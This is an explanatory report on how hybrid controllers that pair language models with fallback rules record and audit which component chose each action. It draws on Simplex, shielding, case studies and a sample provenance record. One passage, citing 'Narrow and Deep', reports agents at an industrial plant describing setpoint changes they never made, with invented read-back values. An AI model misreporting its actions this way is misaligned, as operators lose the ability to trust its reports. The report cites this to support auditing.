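# Recording and auditing which decisions come from the language model and which from fallback rules in hybrid control systems

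## How a language model and fixed rules share control

A hybrid control system combines a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, such as GPT or Claude) with fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers have tried the combination on building heating, power grids, traffic signals and radio links, mostly in simulation. The model can respond to situations and plain-English instructions that nobody wrote a rule for, while the rules are fast and do the same thing every time. Because both contribute to the system's results, engineers can learn little about the model from a good overall result unless they know which component was responsible for each action. They therefore record the source of each decision and audit those records against other evidence.

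### The control loop and its vocabulary

A building thermostat runs a simple control loop. A sensor reads the room temperature (observe), the thermostat compares it with the temperature the occupant wants, called the setpoint (decide), and the heater turns on or off (act). The cycle repeats a minute later. Each action changes the next reading, so a bad decision affects later ones.

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, gave the deciding step of such a loop to a language model. Their system was a 50 × 50 × 60 cm box with a heater and fans. Every 60 seconds, for about 360 minutes, the model received the inside temperature, the outside temperature and the setpoint. It had to return a heater level between 0 and 1, an on-off command for the fan, and an explanation. Of the five models tested, the smaller ones often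 wrongly predicted the effects of the heater and fan, while Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o followed a changing setpoint accurately. The program sent invalid plans back to the model for another try. Many systems can't wait for a second try as this box can, so their designers keep a fixed rule ready instead.

Suppose the model in such a loop outputs "heater at 1.4" on a scale that ends at 1. This output is the *proposal*, the action the language model proposes before any check or change. The *fallback* is a fixed, deterministic rule that supplies the action when the proposal is missing or unusable, such as "full heat whenever the room is more than one degree too cold". The *trigger* is the event that activates the fallback. Here it is an out-of-range value, but it can also be a timeout or an unreadable answer. The room is more than one degree too cold, so the heater runs at 1.0. This is the *executed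 action*, the action the system carries out, whichever component chose it. The *decision source* is the component that determined the executed action and how it did so, which here is the fallback after an out-of-range proposal.

Suppose the program had instead clipped 1.4 to 1.0. The decision source would then be the model, by way of a repair (an automatic change that makes a proposal permissible). The heater would have done the same thing in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

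### Why a model needs something behind it

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of models in networked control, notes that identical prompts can yield different outputs. In a study of 48,000 evaluations over 6,000 questions, *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) found that generation on a hosted service was not reproducible even with greedy decoding, which should remove the variation by making the model always pick its most probable next piece of text. An auditor therefore can't reliably reconstruct a past decision by asking the model the same question again, so the evidence has to be recorded when the decision is made.

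The variation also appears in applied work. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They describe a multi-agent optimizer whose recommendations changed from run to run, and found no study that reported sustained operational deployment.

Whether an answer counts as late depends on the equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the process dynamics set the time budget, and that slow supervisory tasks, with tens of seconds per decision, can tolerate cloud-hosted models. The building controller in *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) acts every 15 minutes and waits about 4 seconds for the model, less than half a percent of the interval. A controller that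 must act every few milliseconds could not use the same model directly.

Some answers arrive on time but are unusable by the receiving program, such as a sentence where it expects a number, or seven values for eight devices. Du and Chan treat most of these problems as ones that control engineers already know how to analyse. They treat the time the model takes to produce an answer as a delay, and a failed or timed-out call as a lost packet, after which the controller keeps the last value it received. They treat hallucination, a plausible but wrong answer, as a disturbance, because the information arrives but is corrupt.

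A simple fallback cannot catch every wrong proposal from the language model. A timer detects late answers and a format check detects garbled ones, but a wrong proposal that is on time, well-formed and within limits passes both checks, and the system executes it.

### Simplex and shielding

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades earlier, with software too complex to verify. Their solution, the Simplex architecture, is usually cited to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation under Sha's supervision, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, summarizes it as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. The name dates back to at least 1995, when Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi presented Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing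 Systems* as a way to upgrade industrial and defence software while it runs. The standard protection at the time was a majority vote among identical computers, which handles upgrades badly. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They run the fast program under a timer, allow it to rearrange the items but not to add, alter or delete any, and then check that the output is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever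 the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person took the fast program's place. A timer, a check on the answer and a simple substitute are also the main parts of a language-model controller with a fallback.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex uses the easier test of whether the system would still be inside its stability margin after executing the command. It rejects the command if it might lead to instability, and otherwise accepts it without confirming that it is correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should hold the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

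*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides the design into a primary controller, a monitor that checks for imminent violations, a safety controller, and decision logic that selects which controller's output reaches the machine. The safety controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, it performs a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

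*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same structure to systems with learned components, and allows the high-performance controller to act only while its safety conditions hold. This is more demanding than a typical language-model fallback, because a Simplex monitor checks the state of the machine, while a timeout or format check examines only the model's answer. Resembling Simplex does not give a fallback the guarantees of a verified controller.

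Shielding, the other precursor, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to keep the learner safe while it is still making mistakes. The shield is a separate program, computed in advance from a safety specification in formal logic (for instance, "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds") and a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave. The computation treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and rules out every state from which the opponent could force a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has enough room to stop.

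The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and correct the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues require minimum interference in both cases, so the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how a shield placed after the learner can modify an unsafe action, replace it with a permitted one, or hand control to a backup controller.

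The position of the shield affects what a log can show. If the shield corrects actions after the learner chooses them, the correction is visible in any log that stores both the original and the corrected action. If the shield instead gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, there is no correction to record, even though the rules shaped the result by limiting the options.

### Four arrangements

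In the most direct arrangement, the language model decides first and fixed rules serve as a backup. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) applies this arrangement to restoring electricity after an outage in simulated grids. At each step, a program lists the feasible actions, such as repairing a line or starting a generator, and ranks them into a shortlist. Language-model agents combine the shortlisted actions into plans, and a power-flow calculation tests the plans. The system executes only the first action of the chosen plan, then repeats the process. A deterministic fallback takes over if a call to the model fails, the answer is unreadable or the action is outside the permitted set. The rules influence even a run with no fallbacks, because they produce the shortlist.

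Some systems reverse this order and apply the rules first, with the model as backup. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, built a controller for simulated telephone-support cases, in which the same situations keep recurring. It computes the best move for each known situation once, in advance, and passes a turn to the model only when the situation doesn't determine what to send. Qwen3.8-27B alone solved 29% of the tasks, the controller alone solved 79%, and the two together solved 96%, with 93% fewer model calls than the model alone needed. *Trace2Policy* (2026), a logistics pipeline, also puts its rules first. In this report, "fallback" always means a fixed rule, so the model in such systems is called a backup.

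Rules may also replace a usable proposal, which is called an override. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured how overrides affected the answers to 600 questions about organizational policy. The system advises people and controls no machinery, but the logic is the same. Switching on the rules changed 401 of the 600 decisions. Of these, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%.

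The average combines very different results for different types of question. On questions about conflicting policies, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 100%, but the reference answer to all 150 was "needs review", and the rules strongly favour sending conflicts to review. On risk classification, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that such rules belong only where a policy is explicit enough to state precisely. They had used these 600 questions while developing the system, so the figures are a better guide to performance on this test set than on new cases.

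Finally, the model may adjust only the settings of a conventional controller, which still chooses the individual actions. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, did this for a simulated radio transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. A numerical optimizer sets the power of each channel on a scale of milliseconds. Every few seconds, the model reads an operator's instruction, such as "Prioritize channels 7 and 8", and returns a weight for each channel and, if needed, a new power budget. The optimizer enforces the budget whatever the model returns, and a clamp keeps the budget in a safe range. If a call to the model fails, the optimizer keeps using the last valid settings.

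For physical systems, Du and Chan favour using the model as a slow supervisor that chooses settings for a fast controller, partly because this makes errors easier to bound. If changing a setting by one unit moves the controller's output by at most *L*, then an error of *δ* in the model's setting moves the output by at most *Lδ*. The system's stability still depends on how well the fast controller absorbs a disturbance of that size.

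Tuning does blur the decision source, however. Wadayama smooths the settings to suppress sudden jumps:

new weight = (1 − *β*) × old weight + *β* × the model's weight

With *β* at 0.5, as in the experiments, each answer from the language model supplies half of the next weight, a quarter of the one after, and so on. The weight at any moment is therefore a blend of several past answers, which the optimizer uses to choose an action. Neither "the model" nor "the optimizer" alone adequately describes the source of that action.

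### The attribution problem

In all four arrangements, the system's success rate is a different measure from the model's. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Its first plans were valid in 40 of 100 problems, which is the model's own success rate as a planner. A separate program checked each plan and returned the errors for revision, which raised the success rate of the whole system to 88 of 100. Samani and Atkeson conclude that estimating the model's reliability requires recording each contribution as the model produced it, before any other component acts on it.

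The combined system's score can also understate the model's performance. In the policy experiment, the model scored 70.7% on risk classification before the rules intervened, and the score fell to 47.3% afterward. Sometimes the model makes no difference to the result. When Wadayama's instruction was to maximize total throughput, the model kept the channel weights equal, and the result matched that of the optimizer running alone.

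A little arithmetic shows why the overall figure cannot settle the matter. Take a system with the model first and the rules behind. Let *f* be the fallback rate, the share of all decisions in which the fallback supplied the action. Let *m* be the success rate of the actions the model supplied and *r* that of the actions the fallback supplied. The system's success rate is then

*S* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *fr*

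Two different systems can have the same overall success rate *S* of 90%. In one, the fallback makes 10% of the decisions and both components succeed 90% of the time. In the other, the fallback makes half the decisions and succeeds in 98% of them, while the model succeeds in 82% of its own, so the model supplies a successful action in only 41% of all decisions. If the system records the source and outcome of every decision, an engineer can separately compute the fallback's share of decisions (*f*) and the success rates of the model (*m*) and the rules (*r*).

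Even then, *m* and *r* do not measure the two components separately. The model's score covers only the decisions in which its proposal was accepted, and these may have been the easy ones. In a working thermostat, the model and the fallback also alternate, so each affects the conditions in which the other acts. If the fallback overheats the room at noon, the model starts from a hot room at 12:01, and the next reading reflects both. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of traffic-signal control, simulated model failures at random and computed the expected result as a weighted average of performance with the model and performance on the fallback. That average is valid because each simulated failure lasted a whole episode, so the two modes never mixed within a run.

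## From the model's answer to the executed action

A language model's answer passes through several steps before a machine acts on it, and at each step another component can take over the decision. The program might not call the model. If it does, the answer may arrive late, be unreadable or break a limit, and other rules can still change or replace a usable answer. The building controller ThermoLLM has one of the simplest versions of this path, so it makes a good first case.

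### One decision in ThermoLLM

ThermoLLM, as Bhatt and colleagues describe it, controls a simulated one-floor office with four zones along the outer walls and one in the middle. Each zone has a heating setpoint, below which the heating comes on, and a cooling setpoint, above which the cooling comes on, so a complete action has ten numbers. Every 15 minutes, the program sends OpenAI's GPT Sol-6 a prompt containing the current readings, a description of how the zones and equipment connect, and a history of up to ten previous steps.

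The model returns a plan for the next 75 minutes, in five steps of 15 minutes. The program reads the answer as JSON, a structured text format, and then checks every pair of setpoints against three conditions:

- The heating setpoint lies between 12.0 and 23.25 °C.
- The cooling setpoint lies between 23.25 and 30.0 °C.
- The heating setpoint is lower than the cooling setpoint.

The two ranges meet at 23.25 °C, so a pair that passes the range checks can fail the last condition only if both setpoints are exactly 23.25 °C.

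The system executes only the first step of the plan and requests a new plan 15 minutes later. But the validator checks all 50 numbers in the plan, although only the ten in the first step are sent to the building. It can therefore reject an answer with an acceptable first step because of a cooling setpoint of 31 °C in the final step, an hour ahead.

After a rejection, a fixed rule immediately supplies all ten setpoints, without a second request to the model. The same rule acts if the call to the model fails. The program clips the rule's setpoints to the permitted ranges and corrects their order if necessary, but it does not adjust the model's setpoints this way. ThermoLLM therefore executes either the model's first step unchanged or an action supplied entirely by the rule. The program logs which one it executed. It also gives the model both the proposal and the executed action, so a fallback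 can influence the model's later proposals.

### ThermoLLM's results and fallback rate

Bhatt and colleagues simulated one January week and one June week in each of three places. They compared ThermoLLM with several controllers, including a rule-based one with a fixed seasonal schedule and DARLIN, a language-model controller that Ko and Jain published in 2025. DARLIN searches a library of 5,092 research papers, has the model summarize the results, and makes a separate request for the setpoints. In the comparison, DARLIN used the same model and 15-minute interval as ThermoLLM.

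The measure of comfort was predicted mean vote, a standard estimate of how warm or cold people would feel, with 0 as neutral. The table gives the share of occupied samples outside the acceptable range of −0.5 to +0.5, so lower is better.

| Simulated week | Rule-based control | DARLIN | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January | 61.95% | 12.87% | 5.39% |
| New York, January | 56.72% | 14.00% | 5.87% |
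| Arizona, January | 21.48% | 14.72% | 9.09% |
| Chicago, June | 18.18% | 20.51% | 19.55% |
| New York, June | 19.79% | 21.88% | 20.84% |
| Arizona, June | 7.96% | 13.11% | 9.65% |

ThermoLLM provided much better comfort than the rules in January and slightly worse comfort in June. The rules used more energy than any other controller in June, and they seem to have done so in January too. Bhatt and colleagues combine energy and comfort into a score that reaches zero only for a controller that is worst on both, and the rules scored 0.000 in all three January weeks. ThermoLLM therefore seems to have used less energy than the rules in all six weeks.

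The fallback supplied 0.0744% of ThermoLLM's actions, averaged over seven runs. At four decisions an hour, that is about three of the 4,032 decisions in the six simulated weeks, or one every two weeks. No calls to the model failed, so invalid answers caused all of the fallbacks.

Three fallbacks amount to 45 minutes of control in six weeks, so the results in the table come almost entirely from actions that the model proposed. The fallback rate measures how often the model's answers were usable, but it is a poor measure of how well they worked. In the June building, a fixed schedule kept conditions slightly more comfortable than a model whose proposals nearly always passed the validator.

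The comparison also does not measure the model's contribution, which would require running the same system on its fallback alone. Bhatt and colleagues describe that fallback only as a set of predefined safe rules and do not say that it is the seasonal schedule in the table.

DARLIN's fallback rate was 0.1181%, or about one fallback every nine days. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.0881 percentage points, so I wouldn't read much into the gap between the two systems' rates. The differences in energy use are more informative. In five repetitions of the Arizona June week, DARLIN used an average of 335.04 kWh (standard deviation 35.61), while ThermoLLM used 304.80 kWh (standard deviation 0.27). DARLIN's average comfort violation rate was 11.76%, against 9.11% for ThermoLLM. One or two 15-minute fallbacks could hardly change a week's energy use by a tenth, so nearly all of DARLIN's variation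 must have come from proposals that the validator accepted.

DARLIN used the least energy of any controller in two of the six weeks, New York in June and Arizona in January, though with more comfort violations than ThermoLLM. It was also slower, at 6.2 seconds per request against 4.1, and more expensive, at $21.58 per run against $13.25.

### Decisions without a model call

ThermoLLM calls the model at every step, but many systems do so only when they need to. Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, describes a controller for a simulated four-way junction. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a small neural network suited to sequences, to predict the next 60 seconds of traffic from the previous 120. For each possible green phase, a formula adds up the predicted queues, waiting times and lane occupancy on the lanes that the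 phase would serve:

*D* = sum over those lanes of (*α* × queue + *β* × waiting time + *γ* × occupancy)

The phase with the highest score becomes the candidate action. The program asks the language model to review it only if queues or waiting times are rising quickly, or if the two best phases have nearly equal scores. Otherwise, the program carries out the candidate action without calling the model. Shi labels the paper's performance figures as illustrative placeholders for real simulation output, so the paper offers no evidence of how well the design works.

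*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on the software that runs language-model agents, uses a more general version of this test. A program prepares a candidate decision. If the decision is permitted and a check confirms that the program can handle the situation, the controller executes it. Otherwise, the controller calls the model. The controller records which route it took and the reason for any rejection. For question-answering tasks, however, the program starts from a draft that the model wrote, so the model can have contributed even when the controller executes the program's candidate.

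A system can also skip a call because the model is too slow. Wadayama's radio controller allows only one call at a time and skips a cycle if the previous call has not returned. The log for that cycle would show no new call, just as it would for Shi's system when traffic is quiet. The two cases need different labels because Shi's program skipped the call as unnecessary, while Wadayama's was still waiting for the model's previous answer.

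### Late answers and second attempts

How often an answer counts as late depends on the deadline the designer sets as well as on the model. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) measured 27 live calls in a system that schedules computing tasks for autonomous vehicles. The average call took 3.0 seconds, and 95% took about 4.3 seconds or less. These times are orders of magnitude longer than the scheduler's time windows, so the model only adjusts the scheduler's parameters from time to time. If no new parameters arrive, the scheduler uses either the last ones it received or a heuristic default.

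The best mode for running the model can also depend on the deadline. In experiments in *Late but Valuable* (2026), a fast mode was the best fixed choice with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, and a mode with a small amount of reasoning was best at 4 seconds. An engineer who shortens the deadline without changing the mode may see more fallbacks even though the model has not got worse.

Programs differ in how they handle an answer they cannot use. ThermoLLM gives up at once, while in *Late but Valuable* the process keeps waiting after the validator rejects a proposal. If nothing valid arrives before the deadline, the decision ends as a timeout, although the original fault was an invalid answer. If the log stored only the last event, an engineer would look for a slow network.

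Other systems return rejected proposals to the model for revision. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, use language-model agents to bring simulated process plants back to safe operation after a fault. The system uses fixed checks and a simulation to test each recovery plan against the plant's safety interlocks and operating limits before anything reaches the equipment. It sends failed plans back to the model for correction, and if it finds no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety system takes over. The robot controller in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) also gives the model the reasons for a rejection, and the model then revises its proposal.

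Retries make fallback rates hard to compare. Suppose one answer in ten is invalid and each attempt fails independently. A system like ThermoLLM, which makes one attempt, would then use its fallback in 10% of decisions. With up to three attempts, the rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, even though the model is equally unreliable. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because a model that fails in a situation once is likely to fail in it again.

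### Repair and override

Some programs correct an invalid proposal instead of rejecting it. In Wadayama's, the model assigns weights to the radio channels, and the program sets any negative weight to zero and then scales the weights to add up to 1. With three channels, a proposal of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 becomes 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and then 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The result still favors the first two channels, as the model's proposal did.

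If the model returns only negative weights, however, the same procedure sets them all to zero, and the program then gives every channel an equal weight. The process began as a repair, but a fixed rule supplied the final weights, so their decision source is the fallback. The power budget in the same answer might still be valid and go through unclamped, in which case the two settings have different sources.

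Shi's traffic controller can handle a proposal that breaks a limit in two ways. Suppose a light has been green for 25 seconds, the maximum is 45, and the language model proposes another 30. The safety filter may repair the proposal by shortening the extension to 20 seconds, or discard it and use the LSTM's candidate. An auditor who knows only that the proposal broke the maximum therefore can't tell which component determined the action.

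The robot controller in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* can also use part of an answer unaltered. The model proposes several candidate motions, and the program executes the highest-ranked one that the robot can physically perform. If the top candidate fails this check, the robot carries out a lower-ranked motion that the model also proposed. I would still count this as an accepted proposal and record that the check changed the selection.

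An override differs from all of these because the model's proposal was valid. Suppose a building controller accepts a ventilation setting from the model, and a fire-alarm rule then shuts the fans down. The setting passed validation, so counting the event as an invalid answer would understate the model's reliability.

A proposal's label can depend on where the designer puts a rule. Shi's safety filter treats a pedestrian's request to cross as a constraint, so a proposal to skip the crossing phase is invalid. If the same rule acted after the validator, the proposal would be valid and the rule would override it, but the traffic light would behave the same way. Two teams can therefore report different numbers of invalid proposals for the same behaviour unless they state which rules belong to the validator.

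### What takes over

When the model's answer is unusable, something else has to supply the action. ThermoLLM's fallback applies fixed rules directly. The one in Chowdhury and Li's power-restoration system compares several plans and chooses the best. If the language-model agent that selects a plan returns nothing, or returns a number that matches no plan, the program computes a score for each plan:

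*S* = *λ*₁*L* + *λ*₂*N* − *λ*₃*V* − *λ*₄*I*

Here *L* is the restored load, weighted by priority, and *N* is the number of critical loads restored, such as essential services. *V* and *I* stand for violations of the voltage and line-loading limits. The four *λ* values are weights that the operator can adjust, and the plan with the highest score is selected.

For example, two plans might both have no violations. Plan A restores a weighted load of 3.0, including one critical load, and plan B restores 3.5 with no critical loads. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both 1, plan A scores higher, 4.0 to 3.5. If the operator lowers *λ*₂ to 0.25, plan B scores higher, 3.5 to 3.25. The fallback is deterministic, but an auditor needs the weights in force at the time to reproduce its choice.

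The plans may still come from a language model, because a separate planning agent writes them and can succeed when the selecting agent fails. The fallback then picks among the model's plans. If the planning agent fails instead, the program builds substitute plans from the list of candidate actions, and the selecting agent can choose among those. Labeling either decision only as "fallback" would leave out the model's part in it. In the tests on the largest grid, which had 118 nodes, every agent returned valid output. The scoring fallback was therefore never used, and those results don't show how well it chooses.

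When the language model's answer is unreadable, Shi's system uses the LSTM's candidate instead. Shi describes this as falling back, but the candidate relies on a trained network's forecast, which can be wrong in ways that a fixed rule can't. It is better to call this a learned backup and label it separately.

The same candidate can also reach the traffic light in three cases: the program did not call the language model, the model approved the candidate, or the model's answer was unreadable. As with the clipped heater level, someone watching the light could not tell which of these had happened.

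Another option is to keep the current plan. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for mobile networks in which the language model sets policy about once a minute and faster programs carry it out. If the model times out, these programs continue with the last validated plan, but if it returns an answer that breaks a limit, the system replaces that answer with conservative defaults.

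A held action needs its own category. The model may have chosen it a few minutes earlier, but for conditions that may since have changed. Counting it as a new model decision would hide the outage, and counting it as a fallback would suggest that a rule chose it.

Some systems have a sequence of fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) defines four for when no candidate action is admissible: braking to a stop, backing up to an earlier position, rerunning the planner with more candidates, and asking a human to take over. The design requires a separate count for each. A single fallback rate would not show how often each one was used.

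### From the command to the equipment

The equipment may not carry out an action exactly as the program chose it. Chowdhury and Li's simulation runs a power-flow calculation after each action. The program cancels the action and restores the grid's previous state if the calculation does not converge, a voltage leaves the range of 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value, or a line exceeds its full capacity. If the log recorded only the selected action, an auditor would credit the model with a change that did not last.

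In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026), GPT-5 operated a simulated ventilation system, setting five dampers, a chilled-water valve and a fan every five minutes. A parser checked the commands, then equipment models and local control loops converted them into airflows within the machines' limits. The airflow through a damper also depends on the fan and the other dampers, so an accepted damper command does not by itself determine the airflow. GPT-5 used 6.8–7.4% less electricity than a strong rule-based controller, but it brought in less outdoor air and met the carbon dioxide limit less often.

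A model's account of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of commands. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), language-model agents operated a live industrial plant through a safety layer that could refuse their commands. In at least four of 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. In one of these runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Source labels taken from those responses would attribute five new actions to the model, although the plant was still running on its old setpoint.

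### The source categories

Each way out of this path gives a category of decision source.

| Source category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | The system executed a valid proposal unchanged | ThermoLLM applies the first step of the model's plan |
| Model repaired | The program altered the proposal to make it permissible | Shi's filter shortens a green light to the maximum |
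| Model overridden | A rule with precedence replaced a valid proposal | A fire alarm shuts down the fans |
| Fallback, with its trigger | A fixed rule replaced a missing or unusable proposal | ThermoLLM's rule acts after an out-of-range setpoint |
| Previous action held | The last valid action or settings stayed in force | He and colleagues' network keeps its plan after a timeout |
| Rule without a model call | A rule acted and the program did not consult the model | Vatsa and Eiers's controller uses a move it computed in advance |

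The fallback category should include what triggered the fallback, because different triggers need different fixes. Frequent timeouts may need a faster connection or a smaller model, while frequent out-of-range values may need a clearer prompt. A system with a learned backup like Shi's needs one more category, and a system with several settings may need a label for each setting.

The labels "model" and "fallback" are not enough once a program repairs the model's proposals. They would be enough for many logs if every system worked like ThermoLLM, which rejects invalid setpoints. A different version of ThermoLLM could clip them instead. If the model proposed a cooling setpoint of 31 °C for one empty zone and nine valid setpoints for the rest of the building, the program would lower the 31 °C to 30 °C and execute the other nine unchanged.

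Labeling this action "model" in the log hides the out-of-range proposal, while labeling it "fallback" attributes to the rules nine setpoints that the model chose and most of the tenth. The choice of label also changes the reported fallback rate. In 1,000 decisions with 100 clipped proposals and 10 true fallbacks, the rate is 1% if clipped proposals count as model decisions and 11% if they count as fallbacks.

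A repair can also change what a proposal means. Suppose the model answers in Fahrenheit and proposes a cooling setpoint of 75, which is about 24 °C and well within the permitted range. The program reads it as 75 °C and clips it to 30 °C, so cooling starts about six degrees Celsius above the temperature the model proposed. If the log held only the label "model" and the executed value of 30, an engineer would probably conclude that the model had proposed a high setpoint to save energy, despite the occupants' discomfort. The label "model repaired", stored with the original 75, would point to the mix-up in units.

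## What a decision record must contain

Every source label needs supporting evidence, like the original 75 in the Fahrenheit example, because an engineer who has only the label cannot check it or find out what went wrong. A *provenance record* stores the evidence of how one executed action was produced. It includes the information the controller had, the model's answer, and what each later step did to that answer.

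### The fields

| Field | What it holds | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input state | Readings, setpoints and instructions, with the time of each reading | Was the action reasonable given the information available? |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model that answered, its settings and the prompt | Did behaviour change because someone changed the model or the prompt? |
| Raw answer | The model's complete output before any processing | Did the model make the mistake, or did the parser? |
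| Parsed proposal | The action that the program read from the answer | What did the model propose, as the program understood it? |
| Validator result | Pass or fail, the broken rule and the validator's version | Why did the program reject the proposal, and would it still do so today? |
| Repair or override | The rule that changed or replaced the proposal, with both values | How far is the executed action from the proposal? |
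| Trigger | The event that activated the fallback | Should an engineer look at the connection, the prompt or the limits? |
| Fallback version | The rule that acted, with its version and parameters | Did the rule work as designed? |
| Executed action | The action that the system carried out | What did the system actually do? |
| Decision source | One of the source categories, such as "model repaired" | Which component's results does this action belong to? |
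| Times | When the program sent the request, received the answer and sent the command | Was the model slow, or was the deadline too short? |

A decision record must contain both the model's raw answer and the parsed proposal, because the parser can make mistakes. Suppose the model writes "0,4" with a decimal comma, and the parser drops the comma and reads 4. The validator rejects 4 as out of range, and the fallback takes over. An engineer who had only the parsed proposal would blame the model for the parser's error.

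A decision record must include the time of each reading, because old data can make a bad decision look sound. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a payment that should score 0.85 for fraud risk but scores 0.62 because some of the data is out of date. The log stores the old data accurately, and nothing in it looks wrong. Measurement times would let an engineer spot a room sensor that stopped updating an hour ago. They would not reveal a sensor that is still updating but badly calibrated.

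The record also needs to give a reason for any empty field. The model's raw answer may be missing because the program never called the model, the call failed, or the deadline passed before the model answered. If an answer arrives late, the program can store it in a second record with the same decision number so that engineers can compare it with what the fallback did.

### An example record

The invented record below covers the earlier heater decision. The model proposed 1.4, and the fallback ordered full heat because the room was more than one degree too cold. "Null" marks a step that did not happen.

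```json
{
  "decision_id": "heater-000742",
  "input_state": {
    "room_c": 18.4, "outside_c": 3.1, "setpoint_c": 20.0,
    "measured_at": "2026-12-01T07:41:59.6Z"
  },
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-09-14",
  "model_settings": {"temperature": 0},
  "prompt_version": "heater-prompt-12",
  "raw_answer": "{\"heater\": 1.4, \"reason\": \"The room is cold.\"}",
  "parsed_proposal": {"heater": 1.4},
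  "validator_result": {
    "passed": false, "broken_rule": "heater_max_1.0",
    "validator_version": "7"
  },
  "repair": null,
  "override": null,
  "trigger": "out_of_range",
  "fallback_version": "full-heat-rule-3",
  "executed_action": {"heater": 1.0},
  "decision_source": "fallback",
  "times": {
    "request_sent": "2026-12-01T07:42:00.0Z",
    "answer_received": "2026-12-01T07:42:03.2Z",
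    "command_sent": "2026-12-01T07:42:03.3Z"
  }
}
```

An auditor can reproduce the fallback's action by hand from the rule's version and inputs. The room was 1.6 degrees below the setpoint, so version 3 of the rule should have set the heating to full, and it did. The record must keep the model's answer word for word, because rerunning the model would not be a reliable check.

If the program had clipped 1.4 to 1.0 instead, four fields would differ. The repair field would hold the change from 1.4 to 1.0, the trigger and fallback version would be null, and the decision source would be "model repaired".

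### Who writes the source, and when

The program that sends the command to the equipment should write the source label when it sends the command, because it has both the final action and the steps that led to it. The software that calls the model has the model's answer but not the validator's result, and the heater receives only the number 1.0.

Working out a decision's source afterwards is unreliable. Suppose an analyst credits the model whenever its proposal matches the executed action. If the model proposes full heat two seconds after the deadline, when the fallback has already ordered it, the analyst will credit the model with the rule's decision. Rerunning the checks later can also mislead, because someone may have changed a limit since. Solozobov treats contemporaneity (here, producing the evidence at the time of the decision) as one of three properties that evidence needs for outsiders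 to judge a decision.

A crash can still leave the log inconsistent with what the controller did. If the controller sends a command and crashes before recording it, the equipment acts without a record. If it records the command first and crashes before sending it, the log contains a command that was never sent. The usual remedy is to record the intended action before sending the command and a confirmation afterwards. Auditors can then investigate the entries that have no confirmation.

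The model's explanation cannot replace the label, because the model writes it before the validator or the fallback acts. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026), language models drove 22 simulated cars on a 230-metre ring road. Every half second, each model received its car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, explained its reasoning, and chose a change in target speed. A separate safety program then determined how much of that change reached the car. It had three escalating overrides, for low speed, a closing gap and emergency braking, and it limited how hard and how abruptly the car could accelerate.

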